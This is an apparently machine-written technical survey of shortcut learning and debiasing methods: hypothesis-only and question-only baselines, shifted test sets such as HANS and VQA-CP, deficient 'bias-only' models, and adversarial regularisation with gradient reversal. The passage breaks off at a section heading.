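# Training against a deliberately deficient model to remove shortcuts from a neural network

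## Shortcuts and the models that expose them

A neural network learns a task from examples, each of which pairs an input with a correct answer, called the label. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels, but the labels do not specify which features of the input it should use. If a feature that is not part of the task predicts the label in the training data, the network can learn that feature and neglect the task. Such a feature is called a *shortcut*, and it stops predicting the label when the data change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many of the known failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem.

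One family of remedies uses two models. The *main model* is the one people will use. Alongside it, researchers train a *deficient model*, deliberately restricted so that it can learn little besides the shortcut, and they penalise the main model for sharing information with it. (Papers also call the deficient model bias-only, biased or partial-input.) The idea grew out of a way of auditing datasets in which researchers remove information that the task requires and measure how well a model still scores.

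### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

Natural language inference offers a clear example of a shortcut. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). For the Stanford dataset SNLI, crowd workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One caption described a woman who sells bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote that at least three people are on the dock (entailment), that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family (neutral), and that she is not taking money for them (contradiction). The correct label depends on the premise, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

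In 2018 two groups found that a model given only the hypothesis can do far better than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, reached 67.0% on SNLI, where the most common label gives 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% against about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a recurrent network on the hypotheses from ten datasets and got 69.0% on SNLI. Their model beat the most-common-label score on six of the ten and matched it on the other four. The gains were largest on crowd-written hypotheses, but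 the problem also appeared in a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from linguistic annotations. There the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models with both sentences.

A classifier of this kind is a *partial-input baseline*, and it succeeds because hurried workers wrote hypotheses in habitual ways. For a contradiction, they negated something or said the people in the caption were sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause, which also made neutral hypotheses longer. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the worked example in the instructions, whose entailed hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors and whose neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick. These habits don't make any individual label wrong,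 but they skew the distribution of the data. The skewed patterns also overlap with real knowledge. A dog is an animal, and a model that stopped using that fact would be worse at inference.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that receive both sentences also take the shortcut. They split the test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the give-away words. That conclusion is a little hasty, since examples that are easy for a weak classifier may be easy for other reasons. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports a more direct test, in which premises were edited to change the correct label while the hypothesis kept its give-away words.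 Full models still used the premise, often despite a strong contrary signal from the hypothesis. A successful partial-input baseline therefore shows that a shortcut exists, but separate evidence is needed to show how much the main model relies on it.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with a core cue that matched the label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut that they amplified in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and linear models showed little. Single words are highly available in this sense, while the logical relation between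 two sentences is not.

### Test sets that break the shortcut

A test set from the same source as the training data cannot reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. Researchers therefore build *shifted test sets*, in which the link between shortcut and label differs from the one in the training data. One of the best known is for visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture.

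Here the partial input is the question without the image. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reported that a question-only model correctly answers 48.2% of the questions in the VQA v1 dataset, compared with 35.1% for always giving the most popular answer to each type of question. The strongest full model tested reached 61.0%, so the image added only about 13 points. If most "What sport" questions in training have the answer "tennis", a model can answer many of them correctly by always replying "tennis".

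To break this, Agrawal and colleagues merged the training and validation data and sorted the questions into groups, each with one question type (the opening words, such as "What color is the") and one correct answer. They then assigned whole groups either to a new training set or to a new test set, so that no combination of question type and answer appears in both, apart from some disagreement among annotators. A greedy procedure chose the groups so that the training set still covered nearly all the words and answers that the test set needs. In the result, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" in training and "skiing" is the most common in the test. The images themselves come from the same source throughout. Accuracy fell steeply for every model they tried:

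| Dataset | Question only (%) | Strongest full model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 | 48.23 | 60.97 |
| VQA-CP v1 | 20.16 | 34.39 |
| VQA v2 | 43.01 | 59.71 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 15.95 | 36.33 |

The full models lost more than 20 points along with the question-only model, which is strong evidence that they had been using the same regularity. But the shift is so systematic that a model could also gain points merely by avoiding the most common training answers, which is a weakness of VQA-CP as a test.

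In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a different shortcut for natural language inference, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. This assumption is false, since "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". But MultiNLI does little to discourage it, with 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. Their test set, HANS, covers this heuristic and two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then filled every template 1,000 times, for 10,000 examples per heuristic. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible and a model could not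 succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses.

Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on HANS when the heuristic gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT, then among the strongest language models, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the failures, which means much of the problem came from the data rather than from limits on what the networks could represent.

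HANS also shows a limit of the partial-input baseline. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis cannot detect it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes the more general point that a dataset can contain trivial patterns visible only in the full input, so a baseline's failure does not show that the data is clean. A deficient model for word overlap must therefore be restricted in some way other than withholding the premise.

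### Partial-input baselines on recent benchmarks

These results concern models and datasets from before 2020, but the same audit still finds shortcuts in newer benchmarks. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only language model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the held-out fifth until every question had been tested. On VSI-Bench, which asks about spatial relations in videos, this training raised the score without any video from 24.7 to 42.7. Over half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". The same training did not improve the score on MMMU, which requires specialist knowledge, yet GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Models seem to answer MMMU questions without the image mostly by using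 what they already know, whereas on VSI-Bench they seem to rely mostly on regularities they can learn from the benchmark's questions and answers.

The second kind is the one that matters for training. Brown and colleagues demonstrated it by fine-tuning a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's own templates. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning could be achieved without the video.

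The problem persists in newer and larger models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and found that four leading models of 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. That ratio includes lucky guesses and knowledge as well as shortcuts. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of shortcuts. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, outscored the radiologists and every leading model tested on held-out questions. Careful benchmark construction can help, since six open models score only 1–9% without the image in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). Some successes on partial inputs are not flaws. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes reasoning models that, given only the answer options, infer the missing question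 and then solve it.

Shortcuts in natural language inference data became stronger when language models replaced human writers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 86–96% accuracy on the resulting data, against 72% on the human-written SNLI. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which occurs more than 10,000 times in its portion of the data.

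### From diagnosis to training

A classifier that succeeds on partial input has learned the shortcut in nearly pure form, and this makes it useful for more than audits. The general recipe has three steps:

1. Restrict a model so that the shortcut is most of what it can learn, for instance by withholding the premise.
2. Train it on the ordinary labels.
3. Train the main model on the full input, with a penalty for resembling the deficient model.

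In symbols, the main model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, R(\text{main}, \text{deficient}),$$

where the first term measures its errors on the task, $R$ measures the resemblance, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much the resemblance costs. Some methods train both models at once, and some build the penalty into the task loss instead of adding a separate term. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, do both, and throw the deficient model away once training ends. They also state the main precondition, which is that someone must know in advance what kind of shortcut to look for.

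What "resembling" means depends on what one compares. It may be the two models' answers, or it may be their *representations*. A representation is the vector of internal activations in which a network encodes an input before it answers:

$$z = f(x), \qquad \hat{y} = c(z),$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $c$ the final classifier and $\hat{y}$ the answer. In the network of Poliak and colleagues, $f$ reads the hypothesis word by word and keeps the largest value that each internal unit takes along the way. The list of those values is $z$.

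The standard measure of shared information is *mutual information*. For two variables $A$ and $B$,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Mutual information measures how many bits of information one variable gives about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. In SNLI, the three labels carry $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits if they are equally common. The baseline classifier sees only the hypothesis and is right 67% of the time. By Fano's inequality, this leaves at most about 1.24 of those bits uncertain, so the hypothesis alone must supply at least 0.34.

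As a penalty, plain mutual information has a defect: two good models share information simply because both are often right. Suppose two classifiers each answer a balanced yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten and make their mistakes independently. They agree 82% of the time, and their answers share about 0.32 bits, although neither has borrowed anything from the other. *Conditional mutual information* removes this part by comparing the two variables separately within each correct label $Y$:

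$$I(A;B \mid Y) = \sum_{y} p(y) \sum_{a,b} p(a,b \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b \mid y)}{p(a \mid y)\,p(b \mid y)}.$$

Conditional mutual information is the information that two variables share beyond what the correct label already explains. It is zero for the two independent classifiers. It is positive when two models tend to make the same mistakes on the same examples, as the main model and the deficient model would if the main model took the deficient model's shortcut.

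## Building the deficient model

A penalty for resembling the deficient model discourages the main model from using anything the deficient model has learned, including useful knowledge. How researchers restrict the deficient model therefore matters as much as the penalty. They can withhold part of its input, give it too little capacity for the task, or limit its training.

### Restricting the input

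The hypothesis-only and question-only classifiers that exposed shortcuts in datasets can serve unchanged as deficient models. For word overlap, the designer can instead train a classifier on only a few hand-designed features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. This classifier cannot distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

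For visual question answering, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, used an even narrower input. Their deficient model receives only the question's type, such as "What color is the", so it can learn only how common each answer is for that type.

### Restricting capacity

Some shortcuts are not in a separate part of the input that a designer could withhold. An image classifier may recognise a swan by the texture of the water around it, and a designer cannot remove texture from a photograph or list every texture in advance. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) instead limited the deficient model's receptive field, which is the area of the image that can influence one internal unit. Their main model, ResNet18, has a receptive field 435 pixels wide.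 Their deficient model, BagNet18, replaces many of ResNet18's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters and has a receptive field 43 pixels wide. It can add up evidence from many patches of that size but cannot detect the overall shape they form.

The same approach works for video. The main model's filters span 19 frames, while the deficient model processes each frame separately, so it can recognise a swimming pool but not follow the swimmer's movement.

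In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021), Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues derived the deficient model from the main model's shallow representations instead of building a separate network. They trained both models at once.

### Restricting the training

A deficient model can even have the same architecture and input as the main model, provided its training favours whatever is easiest to learn. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, demonstrated this by adding an artificial shortcut to MultiNLI. They attached a number to 30% of the hypotheses, and the number encoded the correct label in 60–90% of those cases, depending on the run. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples with the correct number and almost 0% on examples with a wrong one.

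However, a model stopped this early has low confidence in its answers. After one pass through 5,000 examples, it gave most of its answers a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess. Several passes over a smaller sample produced confident answers, and Utama and colleagues chose three passes over 2,000 of MultiNLI's 392,000 examples. They then reduced the weight of examples that this deficient model answered correctly with high confidence. The main model's score on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% that the same weighting achieves with a deficient model designed to rely on word overlap. The main model's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data fell from 84.5% to 81.4%.

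Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained the deficient model on all the data but changed its loss. The usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. They used the generalised cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1,$$

which approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches zero. Its gradient is $p^q$ times the cross-entropy gradient, so examples that the model still gets wrong have less influence. Take one example with $p = 0.9$ and another with $p = 0.1$. Under cross-entropy, the harder example pushes up the score of its correct label nine times as strongly as the easier one. With $q = 0.7$, the ratio is only about two. The model keeps strengthening what it already gets right and is slow to learn the exceptions.

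The main model trains alongside it, and each example receives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\ell_{\text{def}}(x)}{\ell_{\text{def}}(x) + \ell_{\text{main}}(x)},$$

where $\ell_{\text{def}}$ and $\ell_{\text{main}}$ are the two models' cross-entropy losses. An example that contradicts the shortcut gives the deficient model a large loss, so its weight is close to 1.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 74.0%. The gain disappeared, with accuracy at 49.9%, when they trained the deficient model with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the method's own loss. With cross-entropy, the deficient model had learned part of the task as well as the colour, whereas with the method's loss it did little better than guessing when the colour was misleading.

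Later work continued to use this loss. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) reports that the loss works better than cross-entropy even when the deficient models train for only a few iterations. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) combines several classifiers trained this way into one deficient ensemble.

### Recall and precision

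Bahng and colleagues gave two conditions for a good class of deficient models. Let $X$ be the input, $B$ the shortcut, $S$ the signal (the cues that belong to the task) and $G$ the set of models the restriction allows.

- **Recall:** for every joint distribution of $B$ and $X$, some model $g$ in $G$ satisfies $g(X) \approx p(B \mid X)$.
- **Precision:** every $g$ in $G$ satisfies $g(X) \perp S \mid B$, where $\perp$ means "is independent of".

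Recall means that the class can capture the shortcut in every form it takes. Precision means that the output depends only on the shortcut. The condition on $B$ is necessary because shortcut and signal are correlated in the training data. If most frog photographs show a swamp, even a pure swamp detector will respond more often to pictures of frogs. But among swamp pictures, its output should not depend on whether there is a frog.

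If the deficient model has poor recall, it misses part of the shortcut, and the main model isn't penalized for using that part. For example, if the deficient model detects green water but not reeds, the main model can still rely on reeds. Clark and colleagues saw this when they trained BERT against a hypothesis-only model. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong rose from 75.6% to 79.8%, but its accuracy on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, rose only from 61.0% to 62.2%.

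Targeting a single shortcut can also slightly worsen performance on other datasets. Utama and colleagues found that a main model trained to avoid the word-overlap shortcut lost about half a point on two of four other inference datasets and gained just over a point on the other two. When they used their deficient model trained on few examples, which picks up several shortcuts, the main model gained 0.4 to 3.0 points on each of the four.

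Poor precision has the opposite effect, because training then penalises the main model for doing the task. If the deficient model can recognise frogs, the penalty discourages the main model from recognising them too. Bahng and colleagues' texture model has this problem, because a network with a small receptive field can detect a frog's skin pattern, which they count as a genuine cue. They accept that real deficient models will be imperfect, and they combine the penalty with the task loss so that the main model can still use some of what the deficient model has learned.

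Poor precision seems more dangerous than poor recall. It can leave the main model worse than ordinary training would, while poor recall mostly leaves it with a habit it would have had anyway.

### Detecting a shortcut that nobody has named

Restricting the input requires someone to know where the shortcut lies. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, proposed a more general assumption, that a trivial solution to a hard problem is unlikely to hold in new conditions. Evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as object recognition, and engineers have worked on them for decades, so if a very small network can classify an image correctly, it has probably found a shortcut.

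One shortcut detector has a single convolutional layer with four channels. After it is trained, each image in the main model's training is weighted by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the detector's probability for the correct label. The method was tested on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, after adding either a three-pixel coloured line or a faint noise pattern to 30% of the training images. The detector's weights separated images with a shortcut from ordinary ones with over 90% accuracy. Weights from a full-sized network were 70% accurate, the same as labelling every image ordinary. With the small detector, the main model was about as accurate on images with a misleading shortcut as on images with none.

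The detector's size is hard to choose, and Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees a good choice. Clark and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a small model on its own, froze it and then trained the main model against it. The results were always poor and sometimes close to chance. One of their small models reached 67% on VQA v2, compared with 73.4% for the full model, so the main model probably had to avoid many valid strategies.

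Their solution, the *mixed-capacity ensemble*, trains a small and a large model together. Leaving out a correction for how common each label is, the combined prediction and the loss are

$$\hat{y}_{\text{ens}} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\log f_{\text{large}}(x) + \log f_{\text{small}}(x)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(\hat{y}_{\text{ens}}, y) + w\,\text{CE}(f_{\text{small}}(x), y),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $w$ is 0.2. Both models could learn the shortcut, but the second term gives an extra reward only when the small model learns it. The large model is left with the patterns that are too complex for the small one. At test time, the large model normally works alone.

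To keep the large model from learning the shortcut as well, Clark and colleagues want the two models' features, $z_L$ and $z_S$, to be independent given the label, which means that their conditional mutual information is zero. In that case, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid z_L, z_S) \propto \frac{P(y \mid z_L)\,P(y \mid z_S)}{P(y)}.$$

They build this formula into the ensemble. At each training step, they fit a final classifier for each model that predicts the label as well as possible from that model's features alone, then combine the two classifiers' predictions using the formula. Any information in both models' features now counts twice. Suppose both models rely on the same cue, which is right 90% of the time for a balanced yes-or-no label. The combined confidence is $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 99%, although the cue is wrong one time in ten. The average loss is 0.45, compared with 0.33 when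 only one model uses the cue, so training can lower the loss by removing the cue from one of the models.

The next table compares the method with ordinary training and with a deficient model built for a known shortcut. All scores are accuracies on shifted test sets.

| Test set | Ordinary training (%) | Mixed-capacity ensemble (%) | Known shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, coloured backgrounds | 67.8 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
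| VQA-CP v2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| MultiNLI, hard for hypothesis-only | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| HANS | 61.0 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| Animals, misleading backgrounds | 78.4 | 80.0 | 87.7 |

The ensemble recovers much of the possible gain on the first two test sets and little of it on the animal photographs, where the independence constraint actually lowered the score by a point. (On VQA-CP the score reaches 68.4% if the small model may also rule out absurd answers.)

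The ensemble does not remove the problem of choosing a size, either. Two models of equal capacity often did worse than ordinary training, and Clark and colleagues got no benefit from using BERT's third or sixth layer as the small model. They also set $w$ with the help of shifted development data, although a single value worked for every task. The designer therefore still needs some prior knowledge under every method:

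| Method | What the designer must know or assume |
|---|---|
| Withheld input or hand-made features | Where in the input the shortcut lies |
| Small receptive field or single frames | What kind of cue it is, though not each form it takes |
| Low-capacity detector | That it is simpler than the task, and what capacity separates the two |
| Mixed-capacity ensemble | That it is simpler than the task, and roughly how small the small model should be |
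| Few training examples | That the network learns it first, and when to stop |
| Learning from Failure | That it is easier to learn than the task, and that some training examples contradict it |

### When simple does not mean spurious

The last four methods in the table assume that shortcuts are simple and that simple patterns are shortcuts. The first assumption has good support. In two studies, a shortcut did little damage when it was harder to learn than the task. Nam and colleagues trained networks on the coloured digits, using first the digit and then the colour as the label. When the label was the digit, the correlation lowered accuracy on balanced test data from 96.4% to 50.3%. When the label was the colour, accuracy stayed at 100%, because the networks ignored the shape of the digit even though it predicted the colour almost perfectly. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest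 X-ray Classification* (2022) describes the same asymmetry in medical images. A network trained to identify an X-ray's source showed almost no sign of learning the patient's condition, although the two were correlated.

The colour experiment also shows why the second half can fail. When colour is the label, the easiest cue in the images is the one the main model is supposed to learn. A deficient model trained to favour easy cues would learn colour, and training would then penalise the main model for giving the right answer. The images are the same whether or not colour is the label, so simplicity alone cannot identify the shortcut. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make the underlying point that people define the task and that it is not inherent in the data.

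Dagaev and colleagues propose comparing a small network with a large one, since similar scores may mean that a shortcut is present. On coloured digits, a softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, scored 97.0% and a deep network 99.9%. But the regression also scored 90.8% when they trained and tested it on plain digits, without the colour shortcut. When they trained both models on coloured digits and tested them on plain ones, the regression scored 61.7% and the deep network 38.4%, so the regression, which was meant to help detect the shortcut, had learned more about the digits' shapes than the deep network had.

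The prior is about hard tasks, and classifying digits is easy. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this limit, since the method helped less on class pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. The prior is therefore safest where a small model has no realistic chance of doing the task, and weaker where a task mixes easy and hard cases.

### How accurate deficient models are

On ordinary test data, deficient models often come surprisingly close to full models:

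| Deficient model | Task | Deficient (%) | Full (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only classifier | MultiNLI | 54 | 84 | 33 |
| BERT, 2,000 examples | MultiNLI | 61–65 | 84.5 | 33 |
| BagNet18 | 9 groups of objects | 67.7 | 90.8 | 11 |
| Single-frame ResNet18 | 10 actions in video | 50.7 | 54.5 | 10 |
| Small image network | 6 groups of animals | 81 | 90.7 | 17 |

These scores alone cannot distinguish a strong shortcut from poor precision. A better check is to test the deficient model on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label and see whether its accuracy collapses. Bahng and colleagues' model for coloured digits, whose filters cover one pixel at a time, passes this check. It scores 100% when the colours match the digits as in training and 10%, the chance level, when the colours are random.

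The result for BagNet18 is much less clear. When Bahng and colleagues grouped the images by texture and gave unusual combinations of texture and object the same weight as common ones, BagNet18's accuracy fell only from 67.7% to 65.9%. Either the texture groups are too crude a test, or the model relies largely on patterns that belong to the objects.

The BERT model that Utama and colleagues trained on few examples falls in between. It scored 72–77% on examples that a hypothesis-only model gets right and 48–50% on those it gets wrong. The gap shows that the model relied strongly on the shortcut, but 48–50% is still well above chance (33%), so it had also learned part of the task or other shortcuts. In one training run, the model learned nothing and stayed at 33%, but such failed runs are easy to spot and discard.

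The highest score comes from the deficient model in *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which has a single layer. It receives BERT's encodings of only three words from each example and trains for one pass over 2,000 examples. It scored 97.25% on MultiNLI and, with 3,000 training examples, 95.68% on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. BERT, given the full text, scores 84.5% on MultiNLI and 85.6% on FEVER.

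The deficient model's 97% accuracy is doubtful evidence for Li and colleagues' view that a few words suffice to predict the label, because the choice of words can itself reveal the answer. A BERT model already trained on the same examples picks the three words that contribute most to the correct label. If the label is "contradiction", it picks words that point to contradiction, and "not", "no" and "never" rank highest. The test examples also come from the training set. The deficient model needs the correct label to select its input, so it could not make predictions on new data, and Li and colleagues use it only to estimate how strongly each training example depends on a shortcut. Its accuracy is therefore not comparable with the 54% of a hypothesis-only classifier, whose input does not depend on the label.

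## Adversarial training against the deficient model

In adversarial training, the main model and the deficient model, such as a question-only or hypothesis-only classifier, share an encoder. Training changes the encoder so that the deficient model, called the *adversary* in this role, can no longer predict the label from the encoder's output. When researchers use such a classifier to audit a dataset, it has its own encoder, so making it fail would not change the main model.

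### Gradient reversal

In visual question answering, the main model usually encodes the question and the image separately and then combines them. Write $z_Q$ for the representation of the question and $z_I$ for that of the image. The main classifier $c$ uses both, and the adversary $a$ uses only $z_Q$:

$$\hat{y} = c(z_Q, z_I), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{adv}} = a(z_Q).$$

Each training step has four parts:

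1. The question encoder produces $z_Q$, and both classifiers predict the answer.
2. The adversary adjusts its own parameters to lower its cross-entropy loss.
3. The main model adjusts its parameters, including those of the question encoder, to lower its own loss.
4. The question encoder also adjusts its parameters to *raise* the adversary's loss.

The combined objective is

$$\min_{\text{main}}\; \max_{a}\;\; \text{CE}\big(c(z_Q, z_I), y\big) - \lambda\, \text{CE}\big(a(z_Q), y\big).$$

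Because of the minus sign, maximising over $a$ means that the adversary lowers its own loss.

*Gradient reversal* trains the encoder and the adversary in a single backward pass. A layer between them leaves $z_Q$ unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. The adversary therefore receives the ordinary gradient, and the encoder receives the reversed one. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the technique in 2015 for a different purpose, to learn features that do not depend on an example's domain.

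The weight $\lambda$ determines which features training strengthens. Suppose that a small increase in one unit of $z_Q$ lowers the main loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. The increase then lowers the combined loss at a rate of $0.3 - 0.5\lambda$, so training strengthens the unit if $\lambda$ is 0.2 and weakens it if $\lambda$ is 1. A unit that helps only in combination with the image does not affect the adversary's loss, so training strengthens it for any value of $\lambda$.

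The objective has a simple reading in terms of information. The best possible adversary has an expected loss of $H(Y \mid z_Q)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the encoding. Since

$$I(Y; z_Q) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid z_Q)$$

and $H(Y)$ depends only on the data, raising that loss is the same as lowering the mutual information between encoding and answer. This covers *all* information about the answer, including what the task requires. In a well-balanced inference dataset that is harmless, because the hypothesis alone should not reveal the label. A question, however, legitimately narrows down the answers. "What color is the bus?" calls for a colour, and an encoder that hides this from the adversary may also hide it from the main classifier.

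The method also requires a point in the network where the question has been encoded but not yet combined with the image. The recurrent models of 2018–2020 in this section have such a point, but networks like BERT do not, because they mix premise and hypothesis from the first layer. Like any hypothesis-only classifier, an adversary of this kind also cannot detect word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

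### The question-only adversary and the entropy term

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, applied the idea to two existing models, the Stacked Attention Network (SAN) and the stronger Bottom-Up and Top-Down model (UpDn). Their adversary is a two-layer network with 256 hidden units.

They noticed that a large $\lambda$ stripped the encoding of even the question's type, so that the model no longer learned that "What color" requires a colour. It is reasonable to expect "blue" when someone asks about the colour of the sky, provided that the image can change the answer. They therefore added a term that rewards the model for becoming more confident once it has the image:

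$$\mathcal{L}_H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ H\big(a(z_{Q,i})\big) - H\big(c(z_{Q,i}, z_{I,i})\big) \Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a predicted distribution over answers. Suppose the adversary gives "blue" 70% and "grey" 30%, which is 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and the main model, with a picture of an overcast sky, gives "grey" 95% and "blue" 5%, which is 0.29 bits. The difference is about 0.6 bits. The term does not check whether the confident answer is right, and the task loss has to do that.

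The full objective subtracts $\lambda_H \mathcal{L}_H$ from the adversarial objective above. The new term updates only the question encoder. When it could also update other parts of the main model, those parts produced sharply peaked answers regardless of the input, and the model overfitted.

The next table gives overall accuracy (%) on the shifted VQA-CP test sets and on the ordinary VQA validation data.

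| Model | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 26.88 | 55.86 | 24.96 | 52.41 |
| SAN + adversary | 28.02 | 52.01 | 27.24 | 52.18 |
| SAN + entropy term | 27.83 | 54.08 | 25.75 | 52.38 |
| SAN + both | 43.43 | 52.15 | 33.29 | 52.31 |
| UpDn | – | – | 39.74 | 63.48 |
| UpDn + adversary | – | – | 40.08 | 60.53 |
| UpDn + entropy term | – | – | 40.43 | 63.43 |
| UpDn + both | – | – | 41.17 | 62.75 |

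The adversary and the entropy term each add little alone. For UpDn, the adversary alone gains 0.3 points on the shifted test set but loses almost 3 on ordinary data. Together, the two terms add 16.6 points to SAN on VQA-CP v1 and 8.3 on v2, far more than the sum of their separate effects. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the entropy term stabilised training and let them vary $\lambda$ over a much wider range. Without it, SAN's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 began to fall once $\lambda$ passed about 0.2 and had dropped badly by 0.35.

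The changes in accuracy differed greatly by question type. With both terms, UpDn's accuracy on yes/no questions in VQA-CP v2 rose from 42.3% to 65.5%, while its accuracy on questions with other non-numerical answers fell from 46.1% to 35.5%. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall gain of 1.4 points. SAN's accuracy on the other questions, by contrast, rose from 21.7% to 26.0%, although on VQA-CP v1 almost all of its gain came from yes/no questions, where its accuracy rose from 35.3% to 74.2%.

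The choice of loss weights also inflates the results a little. VQA-CP has no validation set, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues started from weights that made all the gradients at the question encoding about equally large, searched nearby, and reported the values that scored best. The best values depended heavily on the model. The adversary's weight was 0.15 for SAN and 0.005 for UpDn, and the entropy term's weight was 25 for SAN and 0.05 for UpDn.

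To check the mechanism, they measured how accurately a question-only classifier answered the training questions from each encoding. It scored 24.8% with the ordinary SAN's encoding and 13.9% with the regularised SAN's. This is a clear drop, but the encoder had been trained to lower the accuracy of this same classifier.

In the published conference reviews of *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, one reviewer had already objected to the underlying intuition. The main model combines question and image through many non-linear layers, whereas the adversary applies a small network to the question encoding alone, so what the adversary can extract from $z_Q$ may not be what leads the main model to ignore the image. Another reviewer called a two-layer adversary "way too naïve" and asked for a stronger one.

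The objection is sound, but it would not apply if $z_Q$ contained no information about the answer, because then no classifier, however deep, could recover the shortcut from it. A two-layer network's failure to recover the shortcut does not show that $z_Q$ lacks this information.

### Better on yes/no questions, worse on most others

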